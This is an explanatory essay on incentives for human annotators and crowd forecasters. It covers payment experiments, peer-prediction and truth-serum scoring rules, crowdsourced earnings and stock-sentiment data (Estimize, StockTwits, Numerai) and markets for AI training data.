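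Requesters still need human labels to check and correct models, and AI evaluation increasingly uses them this way. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines cheap model judgements with a smaller number of human preferences to rank chatbots, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to automatic scores. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers how to divide a limited number of human answers between survey questions. The uncertainty in the result depends on how much the gap between human and model answers varies, so a question where the model is always 4 points too high needs fewer human answers than one where its error is unpredictable.

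People are also worth paying for rare or difficult items, as in CrowdAgent, and for trying out new instructions, as Hartmann's annotators did. Requesters studying what people prefer or find offensive want to measure people's own answers. In a small project, labelling everything by hand can cost less than choosing a model, testing prompts and checking the results.

Many of these jobs need fewer labels than the old crowd projects, but each label has more influence. In the toxicity example, one wrong human label moves the estimate as much as 200 wrong model labels. If the annotators secretly used the same model, the 4-point correction would shrink towards zero and the requester would wrongly conclude that the model had been right. Requesters can easily justify extra checks on 500 labels, even if the same checks would be wasteful on 100,000.

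## Paying for honest effort

Careful labelling takes longer, so annotators who are paid by the label earn less per hour when they are careful. If a label pays 10 cents and takes 30 seconds to do properly, a careful annotator earns $12 an hour, while someone who clicks an answer every three seconds earns $120 an hour until the requester notices. The requester sees the answers but not the effort behind them. Economists call this moral hazard, and it doesn't require dishonesty, since a tired annotator also earns more by hurrying.

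### Paying by the item, the mark or the minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, tested how the unit of payment affects the work. The researchers used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star causes a brief dip in brightness, and people mark these dips on a graph. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers.

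They randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to three kinds of payment, none of which depended on accuracy:

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Cost per graph | Marks that were real dips | Real dips found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 3.3 cents | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 3.7 cents | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 4.6 cents | 71.3% | 49.7% |
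| None (earlier volunteers) | – | – | 65.6% | 51.8% |

People paid by the graph worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the mark made about 40 per cent more marks per graph than the others, and more of their marks were wrong. Paying by the minute gave the best results, but it cost 40 per cent more per graph than paying by the graph, and workers were inactive for 15 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

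Hourly pay did not lead to mass idling, partly because the software ended a session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers also worried about rejection, which would cost them their pay and damage their approval record. Many said they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough.

### Higher pay and performance bonuses

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an experiment on whether higher pay produces better work. Participants reordered shuffled traffic-camera pictures at one of three pay levels and several levels of difficulty. According to The Penn Gazette's report of a talk by Watts, better-paid people did more work but were no more accurate. The magazine describes the money as a bonus for accuracy, but Mao and colleagues describe it as a fixed payment for each completed task. If the payment was fixed, the experiment shows that higher pay attracts more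 work, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding good work.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested performance bonuses by asking 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Everyone received 50 cents. One group could earn an extra dollar by finding at least 75 per cent of the typos that other workers found, and another was promised the extra dollar regardless of performance.

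Workers offered a conditional bonus and workers given an unconditional one both found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers who received only the 50 cents. But fewer than half of the people offered the conditional bonus earned it, so their pay averaged $0.97, compared with $1.50 for those given the unconditional bonus. Each additional typo therefore cost 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

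The unconditional dollar helped, despite what Mason and Watts had found. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers tried harder because they had more to lose if the requester rejected their work. Another part of the experiment supports this. Workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos when they knew that finding a single one guaranteed their 50 cents. In earlier studies, easy tasks or detailed instructions may have left workers with less doubt about what the requester would accept.

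The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while targets of 25 and 75 per cent gave similar improvements, though the improvement at 25 per cent was not quite statistically significant. A target of 100 per cent did not clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers asked to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than those asked to find 25 per cent of what others found, although the two targets were nearly the same. Workers didn't know there were only 20 typos, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding.

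Bonuses helped on only two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried:

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | Little, if at all |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No |

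Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2 per cent of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. The speech task left plenty of room, at 75.4 per cent, but a bonus doesn't help workers understand an accent they can't follow. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether slower workers do better. This test is useful but not conclusive, because slower workers may simply be more careful people. It is also less reliable now that a worker can earn a proofreading bonus by pasting the article into a chatbot.

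These results help to explain why other studies disagreed. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the basic pay, and that the study had no group without a bonus. Yin and colleagues did find that raising the bonus between two similar tasks improved the work and lowering it made the work worse. A requester who starts with a generous bonus may therefore get worse work if they later have to cut it to stay within budget.

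### Bonuses for gold questions in preference labelling

When annotators compare two chatbot answers, they can reasonably disagree, so most comparisons have no right answer to base a bonus on. Requesters can instead base it on a few "gold questions", comparisons where one answer is obviously better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people on Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and picked the safer one in each pair, for £1 plus a 50p bonus if they got both gold questions right. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like the others, while for the rest, the same questions included a sentence saying which answer to select.

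The disguised questions identified careful annotators better than the obvious checks did. People who got both disguised questions right were 92.2 per cent accurate on the other seven comparisons, and people who missed at least one were 81.1 per cent accurate. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. But everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, and annotators may behave differently when the choice is close.

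If workers receive a 50p bonus for getting two such questions right, someone who guesses has a 25 per cent chance of earning it, while someone who is 95 per cent accurate has a 90 per cent chance. Being careful therefore raises the expected bonus by about 33p. At £9 an hour, that would pay for roughly two minutes of extra work, or 14 seconds per comparison, which would be enough for short answers but not for a page of computer code.

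Adding gold questions helps less than one might expect if annotators know how the bonus works. With a hundred gold questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, a person who could score 95 can make less effort and still be fairly sure of the bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far such schemes fall short of an ideal one in which the requester can observe effort. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 25 to 100 checks would cut the shortfall by about 58 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. A small payment for each correct gold answer gives people a reason to keep trying after they are sure to pass.

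Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether annotators' preferences are consistent, which doesn't require a right answer. This can help find people who click at random, but anyone who always picks the longer answer would look perfectly consistent.

### Paying people who agree

If nobody knows the right answer, the requester can pay annotators based on how their answers compare with one another's, a method called *peer prediction* (Vaughan, 2018, *Making Better Use of the Crowd*). The simplest version pays two people whenever they give the same answer.

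Suppose annotators are paid when their labels agree, half of all pictures contain a dog, and each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time. Two honest annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both always say "dog", they agree every time, so they earn more without looking at the pictures.

Paying for agreement can also penalise an honest worker even when all their colleagues are honest. Suppose only 5 per cent of the pictures contain a dog and Ana thinks she sees one. Most apparent dogs are mistakes, so there is only a 30 per cent chance that Ben will say "dog" about the same picture. Ana will usually earn more by saying "no dog". If everyone reasons this way, the requester will receive no reports of dogs.

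Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a better rule in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). Earlier rules mostly assumed that people already had an opinion and only needed a reason to report it truthfully. An annotator must first do some work to form an opinion, so the payment has to cover that effort too. In a simple version of their rule, Ana and Ben both label picture 1, Ana alone labels picture 2 and Ben alone labels picture 3:

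score = (1 if their answers to picture 1 match) − (1 if Ana's answer to picture 2 matches Ben's to picture 3)

The second part measures how often their answers match when they are looking at different things. With equally common classes and 80 per cent accuracy, the average scores are:

| What Ana and Ben do | Same picture | Different pictures | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
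| Both guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ana is honest, Ben guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Like the top half of Cohen's kappa, the score subtracts agreement by chance from observed agreement. This also solves the problem with rare dogs. If Ana sees a dog and says so, she has a 30 per cent chance of matching Ben on that picture, compared with 23 per cent on a different one. An honest report therefore earns her 0.07 points on average, and saying "no dog" would lose her the same amount. But when dogs are that rare, the average honest score over all pictures is only 0.03, so the requester must offer more money per point to make careful work worthwhile.

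Even with equally common classes, the payments are noisy. An honest pair scores +1 on 34 per cent of the shared pictures, 0 on half and −1 on 16 per cent. The expected average is two standard errors above zero only after about 58 shared pictures. If working carefully costs Ana 5 cents more in time per picture than guessing, the requester must pay at least 28 cents per point to cover the difference. Her basic pay must also be enough to cover the occasional loss of 28 cents.

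### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published a different rule, the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward honesty about opinions as well as facts. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule favours answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

The score has two parts. The first, called the information score, is

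log (share who gave your answer / average prediction of that share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The second part, the prediction score, is

α × Σ (actual share of each answer) × log (your predicted share / actual share)

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The requester uses the number α to set how much predictions count.

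The rule works because people's own opinions tell them something about everyone else's. Suppose that either 40 or 20 per cent of people find a certain post offensive, and both possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Someone who finds it offensive has a reason to think the higher figure is right, and predicts 33 per cent. Someone who doesn't predicts 29 per cent. If everyone else is honest, their average information scores are:

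| | Finds the post offensive | Doesn't find it offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an honest answer | 0.054 | 0.010 |
| Gives the opposite answer | −0.055 | −0.104 |

People on both sides do better by answering honestly, even though those who find the post offensive know they are probably in the minority. They expect the typical prediction of how many people share their view to be too low, which would make their answer more common than predicted.

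The guarantee depends on people sharing the same view of what the result might be. Even then, if everyone already knows that exactly 20 per cent of people find the post offensive, predictions match the result, both answers score zero, and people have no financial reason to be honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh also point out that Prelec's rule needs a large number of people to answer each question, though they cite a later version that works for small groups. The rule would suit a survey better than a labelling job with five labels per item, and asking for predictions makes every question take longer.

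### How workers can defeat these rules

Workers can beat the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule by agreeing on a code that varies from item to item. If everyone says "dog" for pictures with even file numbers and "no dog" for the rest, their answers always match on the same picture and match half the time on different ones. They earn 0.50 per shared picture, nearly three times the honest score. Pairing workers at random and hiding file numbers makes this harder, but doesn't help if workers can recognise an item and discuss it on a forum.

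Annotators comparing two chatbot answers can also earn 0.50 without conspiring or reading either answer, if they all choose the longer one. Answers copied from the same chatbot would match nearly as often. In these cases, the rule pays more for taking a shortcut than for careful judgement. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown analysed this problem in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. They showed that a requester who has some trusted answers can do better by paying people for matching those and paying a flat amount for everything else.

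Workers can also coordinate to avoid effort under Prelec's rule. If everyone says "offensive" and predicts that everyone else will too, they all score zero. When α is 1, honest people also average zero, because the scores sum to zero. An organised group would therefore lose nothing, on average, by skipping the work.

Honest people with minority views can also earn less. Dina and Emil, from the earlier example, each matched the majority's view on 77 of 100 posts, Dina because she held different opinions and Emil because he often guessed. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and both annotators are paired with people who share the majority's view and make mistakes on 5 per cent of posts. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, Dina and Emil each average 0.24 per post, compared with 0.41 for someone in the majority who is as careful as Dina. Dina could get the higher score by answering as she expects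 the others to. A requester who wants her opinion should not use this rule, or should at least compare her with people who share her background.

Workers may not understand these rules at all, in which case the mathematics can't influence them. The best evidence that comparing workers can still help comes from *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), which tested fourteen social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. It reports that people were most accurate when their pay depended on anticipating how others would answer. Ho and colleagues add that fining people for disagreeing with others also helped, although the amounts were only 3 cents on a base of 30. The instruction to think about other people's answers may have made workers more careful regardless of the formula. Workers are also unlikely to coordinate in a short, one-off task, so these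 results don't show that the payments would still work after months of use with the same workers.

For factual labels, a requester who can get some reliable answers should base bonuses on those before trying peer prediction. Peer prediction is more useful when reliable answers are unavailable and workers can't easily coordinate, but even then the requester should run a pilot to check whether it helps.

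### Unpaid motives, and what happens when money is added

Volunteers contribute for reasons other than money. The ESP game made labelling fun. Duolingo, a language-learning app, originally had learners translate web pages as practice. Planet Hunters lets amateurs take part in real astronomy, and some of its volunteers wrote their own software to analyse the data. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, lets them use the models for free and reveals the models' names after they vote.

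Different motives encourage different kinds of effort. A language learner benefits from trying to translate a sentence well. A Chatbot Arena user gets the free answers and learns the models' names even after a careless vote, so those rewards encourage people to vote, but not to vote carefully. People who take part because a game is fun may lose interest if the remaining items are dull.

A worthwhile purpose can motivate paid workers too. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to label medical images. They told some workers that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, gave others no explanation, and told the rest that their labels would be thrown away. Workers who knew the purpose labelled more images, but not significantly better. Those who expected their labels to be thrown away produced worse ones. Explaining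 the purpose adds almost nothing to the cost, so requesters should do it whenever it won't bias the answers.

Adding a small payment to volunteer work can backfire. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. Large bonuses for correct answers improved scores, but students offered very small bonuses did worse than those offered none. One explanation is that a token payment makes people think of a favour or a challenge as a badly paid job, although psychologists disagree about how common this is.

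Mao and colleagues' results can't settle the question for crowdsourcing, because their volunteers and paid workers were different people using slightly different software. The volunteers found the most dips overall and were less affected by difficulty than the paid workers, but that may reflect the experience of enthusiasts who had chosen astronomy. The study didn't test how those enthusiasts would have worked for 8 cents a minute.

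If Common Voice paid people to clear its backlog of unchecked recordings, it could start with a few randomly chosen languages and see whether unpaid recording and checking fall there compared with the other languages. If paid checking drives away voice donors, the project could lose speech that it would struggle to replace.

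## Crowdsourced forecasts and labels for financial trading

Anyone who keeps financial forecasts can score them all once a company announces its profit or a share price moves, whereas annotators who label photographs rarely find out whether they were right, and often nobody else does either. Requesters of financial forecasts therefore have little need for gold questions or for payment rules that work without known answers.

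Telling skill from luck takes a lot of forecasts. Someone who beats the professionals' average 55 per cent of the time needs about 400 forecasts before their success rate is two standard errors above 50 per cent. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 2,516 users of a forecasting website, at least half of whom made no more than two forecasts in the sample.

### Earnings forecasts: Estimize

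That website was Estimize, founded in 2011 by Leigh Drogen, a former hedge fund analyst. Anyone can submit a forecast of a company's earnings per share, its quarterly profit divided by the number of shares. About a third of the users in Da and Huang's sample were financial professionals, and a fifth were students. Estimize averages users' latest forecasts, excluding any forecasts it considers unreliable, and sells the data to institutional investors.

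Estimize contributors receive points, publicity and occasional prizes, such as an Apple Watch. They gain points for beating the average forecast of Wall Street analysts and lose points for doing worse. Bold forecasts gain or lose far more points. Estimize keeps the exact scoring formula secret, which makes it harder to game.

Jame, Johnston and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Crowdsourced Earnings Forecasts*, tested whether crowdsourced forecasts add anything to those of professional analysts. They used 51,012 forecasts from 2012 and 2013, made by 3,255 people for 1,874 companies. One day before an earnings announcement, the crowd's average forecast was about as accurate as the analysts'. But an average of both groups' forecasts was more accurate than the analysts' alone 64 per cent of the time.

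Much of this advantage had little to do with special knowledge. Analysts tended to forecast slightly too low, which gives companies an easy target to beat. They also forecast early: about half of the Estimize forecasts came in the last two days before an announcement, compared with under 2 per cent of the analysts'. Jame and colleagues allowed for these differences in further comparisons:

| Comparison | How often the combined average was closer |
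| --- | --- |
| Analysts' forecasts as published | 64% |
| After correcting the analysts' usual bias | 59% |
| Forecasts made on the same day, allowing for bias | 54% |

A combination that added nothing would win about half the time. The last row uses a different sample, so the steps are only roughly comparable, but new information appears to account for about 4 of the original 14 percentage points.

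The odds that the combined average would be the more accurate forecast rose by 13 per cent with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of contributors (on a logarithmic scale), which would take a 64 per cent chance to about 67 per cent. With more than five contributors, the crowd's average also reflected investors' expectations better than the analysts' average did, judging by how share prices reacted to the announcement. But companies with seven or more contributors were about four times as large as those with one. The accuracy comparison adjusts for size, though popular companies may differ in other ways too.

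Crowdsourced forecasts may also have improved professional ones. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, found that analysts' short-term forecasts became less biased for companies added to Estimize than for similar companies. Less biased professional forecasts help investors who never look at Estimize, but they leave the crowd with less bias to correct.

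### Hiding other people's forecasts

Estimize originally showed users the crowd's average forecast and every individual forecast before they submitted their own. This made copying easy, but averages, like majority votes, work best when people make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. One person forecasts 90, and another privately expects 108 but moves halfway towards the first forecast after seeing it:

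| | First forecast | Second forecast | Average | Error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second person can't see the first forecast | 90 | 108 | 99 | 1 cent |
| Second person sees it | 90 | 99 | 94.5 | 5.5 cents |

Copying cut the second person's own error from 8 cents to 1, but it made the average worse because the two mistakes no longer cancelled out. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

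Here the average squared error fell from 82 to 50.5, while the variance fell much further, from 81 to 20.25.

Da and Huang found this pattern in Estimize's records of who had viewed the page. Individual forecasts made after viewing it were about 0.7 cents more accurate. But when they averaged the forecasts of viewers and non-viewers separately for 2,127 earnings announcements, the non-viewers' average was more accurate 59 per cent of the time.

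People may have looked at the page when they knew little themselves, so in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. The website hid the crowd's forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users, who could still see past earnings and the Wall Street average. The researchers matched each blind forecast with the nearest in time, within 24 hours, from a user who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs.

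The blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate in 62 of the 103 cases. This is fairly good evidence, though weaker than the paper suggests. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but chance alone would produce at least 62 wins about 2 per cent of the time.

Users who forecast blind saw everyone else's forecasts after submitting, and could then revise their own. In a pilot with 13 announcements, the average of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once. However, the error was 3.2 cents lower in total across the ten announcements where the blind average was better, and higher by the same amount across the two where it was worse, mostly because of the drug company Gilead, so the blind forecasts would not have helped an investor who cared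 about the size of the errors.

Estimize nevertheless began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. For the same set of stocks, it beat the Wall Street average 56.7 per cent of the time before the experiment and 64.1 per cent of the time after the switch. This comparison has no control group, but its result is in the same direction as the experiment's. The improvement was largest for stocks with ten or fewer forecasts (from 54.9 to 64.2 per cent) and smallest for those with more than 30 (from 62.4 to 66.7 per cent).

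A contributor who wants to be accurate therefore has a small incentive to copy, even though copying harms the group. The users whose forecasts others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but the crowd still followed them. When these users forecast above the crowd's average while the share price was falling, the final average tended to become less accurate. Hiding forecasts until people have submitted their own costs almost nothing, and other projects that average people's estimates should probably do the same.

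### Posts marked bullish or bearish: StockTwits

StockTwits is a social network where people write short posts about shares, and their main reward is an audience. They can mark a post as bullish (they expect the price to rise) or bearish (they expect it to fall), so nobody else has to guess what they meant.

Researchers and investors combine the labels into measures of mood and disagreement. If a bullish post counts as 1 and a bearish post as −1, the average measures mood and the standard deviation measures disagreement. The standard deviation is 1 when posts are evenly split and 0.6 when 90 per cent are bullish.

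*Why Don't We Agree?* (Cookson and Niessner, 2020) uses StockTwits to study why investors disagree. Users state their investment approach in their profiles, for example "fundamental" if they study companies' finances or "technical" if they study price charts. Users with the same approach probably disagree because they have different information, while those with different approaches may interpret the same information differently.

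The sample had 1,442,051 posts by 12,029 users from January 2013 to September 2014, according to a summary with the same title by Bhasin (2020). A model labelled the posts that their writers had left unlabelled. About 69 per cent of the posts were bullish, so a fund that bought whenever most posts were bullish would be buying most of the time.

Disagreement within groups and disagreement between groups each made up about half of the total, but disagreement within groups had a much stronger link to trading. A one-standard-deviation increase within groups was associated with a rise in abnormal trading volume four times as large as that for the same increase between groups. (Bhasin gives a range of 2.5 to 4 times.) The result was similar for opinions posted before the market opened, which the day's trading can't have caused. *Investor Disagreement* (2023), by the same two researchers, reports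 that the general link between disagreement and volume held through 2021.

Averaging the labels into a single measure of mood would discard this information. But high volume doesn't show which way the price will move, and StockTwits users are not obviously good at predicting the direction. Jame and colleagues cite early evidence that users' stock picks did worse than chance. *Wisdom or Whims*, which covers 96 million messages by nearly 840,000 users, finds that some users are more informative than others, depending on the strategies they use.

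Labels can be useful to a professional even when the crowd is wrong. Cookson, Fos and Niessner (2025) found in *Does Disagreement Facilitate Informed Trading?* that disagreement among unsophisticated users made it easier for better-informed investors to buy and sell. Investors with good private information need people to trade with, and a divided crowd provides them.

StockTwits users also choose whom to follow, which makes their opinions less independent. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins studied 400,000 users in *Echo Chambers* (2021) and found that bulls were five times as likely as bears to follow someone bullish about the same share. Over 50 days, a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Beliefs formed in this way were associated with lower returns later.

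The mood on one platform is also a poor measure of what investors in general think. *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared StockTwits with Twitter and Seeking Alpha, a site for investment articles. Users of the three platforms paid attention to the same shares at the same times, but the mood on one platform had little in common with the mood on the others.

### WallStreetBets and sudden growth

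In January 2021, members of WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, helped push shares in the video-game retailer GameStop from under $20 to a peak above $480. The forum grew from about two million members to more than eight million within weeks.

In *Place Your Bets?* (2024), Daniel Bradley and colleagues studied the forum's "due diligence" reports, in which members argue for or against buying a share. The recommendations helped to predict later returns before the GameStop episode, but not afterwards. The researchers attribute this to a change in the forum's culture, though so many things changed at once that nobody can isolate the effect of the extra members.

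Estimize got better with more contributors, so size alone is unlikely to be the problem. Estimize grew more gradually, asked for numerical forecasts it could score, and reviewed newcomers' forecasts. A forum that attracts people by making a share famous is likely to get newcomers interested in the same share for the same reason.

Newcomers can also make good reports harder to find, even when they don't displace them. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are useful, and 300 more arrive, of which 6 are useful. The number of useful reports rises to 26, but their share falls from 20 to 6.5 per cent. This slightly helps readers who can recognise good reports, but leaves those who average all the reports much worse off.

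AI-written posts could have the same effect without any new members, because one person can now run many accounts that post fluent text. The evidence from StockTwits is a weak guide to this risk, since even the data in *Wisdom or Whims* end in June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT appeared. A fund that counts labels should at least check whether its results depend on new accounts or on groups of accounts that post nearly identical opinions.

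### Predictions with money at stake: Numerai

Extra accounts are less useful at Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, because it weights contributors by how much money they stake. Numerai gives data scientists disguised stock-market data, which they use to train models and submit predictions for many shares. They can stake Numerai's own cryptocurrency, NMR, on their predictions. The fund trades on an average weighted by stake, which excludes predictions with no stake. A stake of 1,000 tokens therefore carries the same weight in one account as it does split across a hundred.

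Numerai's *Staking* argues that risking money separates good-faith predictions from noise, since anyone can be right by luck. But a stake is only evidence of confidence, so an overconfident contributor with plenty of money can have a lot of influence until the losses mount up.

Since 6 November 2026, the return on a stake in the main tournament has been

return = 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

with a maximum gain of 200 per cent and a maximum loss of 100 per cent. NCORR is the correlation between the contributor's adjusted predictions and the results over 60 days. NMMC measures what the predictions add to the combined forecast. To calculate this kind of score, Numerai removes the part of a prediction that the combined forecast already contains and checks how well the rest matches the results.

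If NCORR is 0.01 and NMMC is 0.002, the return is 0.08 + 0.064, or 14.4 per cent, so a stake of 100 tokens earns 14.4. An exact copy of the combined forecast would earn nothing for NMMC, but would still earn 8 tokens if it had the same NCORR. If the return is negative, Numerai destroys the lost tokens, so it doesn't profit directly from contributors' mistakes.

The uneven limits may leave a loophole. Someone could stake equal amounts on a set of predictions and on its exact opposite. Normally the gain and loss would cancel out, but at a score of 150 per cent one stake would gain 150 per cent and the other would lose only 100 per cent. This probably matters little, because that score is about ten times as large as the one in the example.

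Even accurate predictions are less useful to a fund if they change constantly, because acting on the changes incurs trading costs. Numerai scheduled a further rule for 14 November that reduces payouts when predictions change a lot between rounds. At a churn score of 0.2, for instance, a contributor would keep about 54 per cent of a gain.

Numerai (2026) reports paying out $182,039 worth of NMR in January, which would come to about $2.2 million over a year. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge fund Numerai secures $500m JPMorgan allocation*, the fund expected its assets to grow to nearly $1 billion. A year's payouts would equal about 0.2 per cent of that amount.

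Numerai's fund returned 25.45 per cent after fees in 2024, which Numerai calls its best year. That return doesn't show how much the crowd contributed, because Numerai also chooses the data, controls risk and makes the trades. Comparing the crowd's forecast with the average of Numerai's own benchmark models, over many years, would be a better test.

Contributors can now also have AI agents run the whole research process. If many use the same agent, their models may become more alike. The NMMC part of the payout should discourage this, since a prediction that resembles everyone else's adds little.

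### Manipulating prices and keeping signals private

People who supply financial data may own the shares they are judging. Jame and colleagues note that some investors share an honest forecast so that the price reflects it sooner, a practice known as "talking your book", while others may try to mislead the market.

One contributor can easily distort the average forecast of a small crowd. The median announcement in Jame's matched sample had three Estimize contributors, so one forecast that was 12 cents too high would raise the average by 4 cents. With 16 contributors, the same forecast would raise it by less than a cent. Estimize limits how extreme forecasts can be and removes suspicious ones, but a manipulator could stay within the limits.

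Jame and colleagues cite a study of 142 manipulation cases that American regulators pursued between 1990 and 2001. About 83 per cent involved relatively inefficient markets, which Estimize users tend to avoid. In one case, 14-year-old Jonathan Lebed moved the share prices of 11 small, rarely traded companies by posting on Yahoo message boards. These cases are old and cover only people who were caught, but they suggest that investors should be most suspicious of crowd data about obscure companies.

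Contributors may also stop sharing a signal once they know it works. A signal that adds 2 percentage points to annual returns is worth $2,000 a year to someone with $100,000 to invest and $20 million a year to a fund with $1 billion. A data scientist with modest savings may earn more by supplying it to a fund, while one who can raise outside money has a reason to trade on it privately. Numerai's payouts depend on the size of the stake, so a contributor with few tokens earns little even from an excellent model. Selling the same signal to several funds would bring in more money at first, but each buyer's trades would move prices and leave less profit for the others.

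## Valuing and trading contributed data

A trading signal loses value as more funds use it. Most other data keeps its value better, because ten AI developers can train on the same recording without degrading it. It is harder to agree on a price and then divide the money among the people who supplied the data.

### How data reaches a buyer

Some apps let people sell their data directly. Neon, launched in September 2025, recorded users' phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. It advertised 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users and 15 cents for other calls, up to $30 a day, according to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*. Neon said it recorded only its own user's voice on the lower-paid calls. 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls hits #2* reports that Neon promised users hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. At 15 cents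 a minute, earning $1,000 a year takes about 18 minutes of calls every day. Neon shut down within weeks over a security flaw, but Aiello's (2026) *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* reports that it relaunched that November and now has $25 million.

Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a service that opened in August 2026. Verb's app tracks activity such as shopping and social media use. Users choose what it collects, set a price with the help of an estimate, and can refuse to sell to particular companies. Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly have struggled to catch on.

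A broker gathers data from many people and sells it in bulk, so the buyer has only one contract to negotiate. Websites can do this with their users' posts. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) report that Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

In a data cooperative, contributors pool their data and decide together who may use it. A data trust gives that decision to trustees, who must act in the contributors' interest. Vana, a start-up that came out of MIT, asks users to pool their data and choose collectively which companies can train on it. Acting together can improve people's bargaining position. Journalists at Le Monde used their union to win a 25 per cent share of revenue, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and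 Kazlauskas, 2025).

An exclusive contract limits the data to one buyer, who must compensate the owner for lost sales to others. If four labs would each pay $100,000 for a dataset, an exclusive buyer has to offer at least $400,000. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite News Corp's contract with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, as a case where exclusivity raised the price.

In China, a record of a user's activity could sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420), and a record of a complete piece of work for around 10,000 yuan, according to people in the industry interviewed for Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (3 November 2026). These are quoted prices from unnamed sources, so they may reflect the best offers rather than typical sales. The other unit prices below, apart from Neon's, come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

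| Data | Price | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone call, per minute (Neon, 2025) | 15 or 30 cents | Advertised to users |
| Video, per minute | $1 to $4 | Reported deals |
| Music track | €0.30 to €2 | Reported deals |
| Book (HarperCollins) | $5,000, half to the author | Reported deal |
| Record of user activity (China, 2026) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | Reported by industry sources |
| Record of a complete task (China, 2026) | About 10,000 yuan | Reported by industry sources |

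Neon's rate is what contributors receive, while the Chinese prices are what labs pay suppliers. In Huxiu's article, the founder of a profitable app was tempted to sell records of what its users had done.

### Why data is hard to price

A buyer can copy a dataset at almost no cost, so the seller has to rely on contracts to stop it from spreading. A dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. A thousand videos of people loading dishwashers could be very useful to a robot company that has none, but would hardly help one that has a million. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Markets* that the value can also fall if a competitor gets the same data.

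Buyers also want to inspect data before paying, but once they have seen all of it they can keep a copy. Even a full inspection wouldn't show whether the seller has the legal right to sell it.

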